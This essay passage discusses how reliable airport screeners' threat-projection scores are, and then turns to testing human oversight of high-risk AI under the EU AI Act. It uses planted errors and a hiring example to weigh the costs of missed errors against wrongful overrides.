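Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose projection scores fall below a minimum must take extra training and pass an image test before they return to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Yet Buser and colleagues cite guidance that scores with consequences for individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. In the last half-year of their data, only 18% of screeners had seen enough projections for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8.

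Suppose the minimum score is 75%, and an airport has 500 screeners who would each detect 85% of projected items in the long run. About 34 of them would fall below the minimum by chance if each had only 20 trials, compared with one or two if each had 100. Small samples can also hide poor performance. A screener who detects 70% in the long run has about a 42% chance of reaching the minimum over 20 trials.

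Chance can also give one screener harder images than another. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend combining enough data, using a large and representative image library, and adjusting for factors such as the angle of the weapon and the clutter in the bag. Without that adjustment, a screener could lose pay because several of the knives they were tested on were shown edge-on.

A low score is therefore a better reason to check a screener's performance further than to punish the screener. The EU procedure partly follows this principle. A standard test decides whether the screener can return to work, but the screener has to stop working first. Penalties can also distort the score, because a screener who fears missing a projection can press the button more often, which raises the score and sends more harmless bags for a search.

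### Testing human oversight under the EU AI Act

Organisations may also come to use planted errors to show that they comply with the law. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to interpret the output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit scoring.

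These duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. Organisations that follow the official standards can presume that they meet the corresponding requirements, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management. The rest were still in development, so organisations don't yet have an official standard for testing whether oversight works.

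Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests of human oversight to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias and that a stop button exists. In an experiment, researchers would record whether overseers detected and correctly overrode wrong outputs while monitoring the system for a set time. Planted errors would suit experiments, although Langer and colleagues don't specify how to obtain the wrong outputs.

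A recent checklist shows the limits of the first approach. The checklist, in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), covers whether an organisation has adopted measures against over-reliance, such as showing several possible outputs instead of one, and whether more than one person oversees each case. An employer could answer yes to both and still have overseers who accept nearly every wrong rejection.

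Langer and colleagues note that experiments need specialist staff, that their results may not apply to other settings, and that they might need repeating whenever the system or the overseers change. This could be a heavy burden for a small company. For some harms, such as unfairness, researchers also have no agreed way to tell which outputs are wrong. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. But an oversight process can do well on a checklist and still fail in practice, so regulators could also require experiments wherever a missed error would do serious harm.

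In hiring, a planted rejection must not keep a real applicant from getting a job. The employer could use invented applicants or applications it has already decided. Invented applicants must not take interview places from real ones.

Even a well-designed experiment can't settle what counts as effective oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar, lists detecting and overriding wrong outputs among the possible measures. The seminar's legal group concluded that any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a value judgment. Suppose a hiring system rejects 1,000 suitable applicants a year. Overseers who catch 90% of these errors leave 100 applicants rejected, while those who catch 60% leave 400. Researchers can estimate both numbers, but someone else has to decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable.

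The threshold should also cover mistakes that overseers introduce. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from the same seminar, describes good oversight as intervening on wrong outputs while trusting right ones. If the hiring system also correctly rejects 20,000 unsuitable applicants, overseers who reverse 5% of those decisions will put 1,000 unsuitable people forward, more than the 900 suitable ones they rescue at a catch rate of 90%. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the burden of interviewing unsuitable people compares with the harm to suitable applicants who lose the chance.
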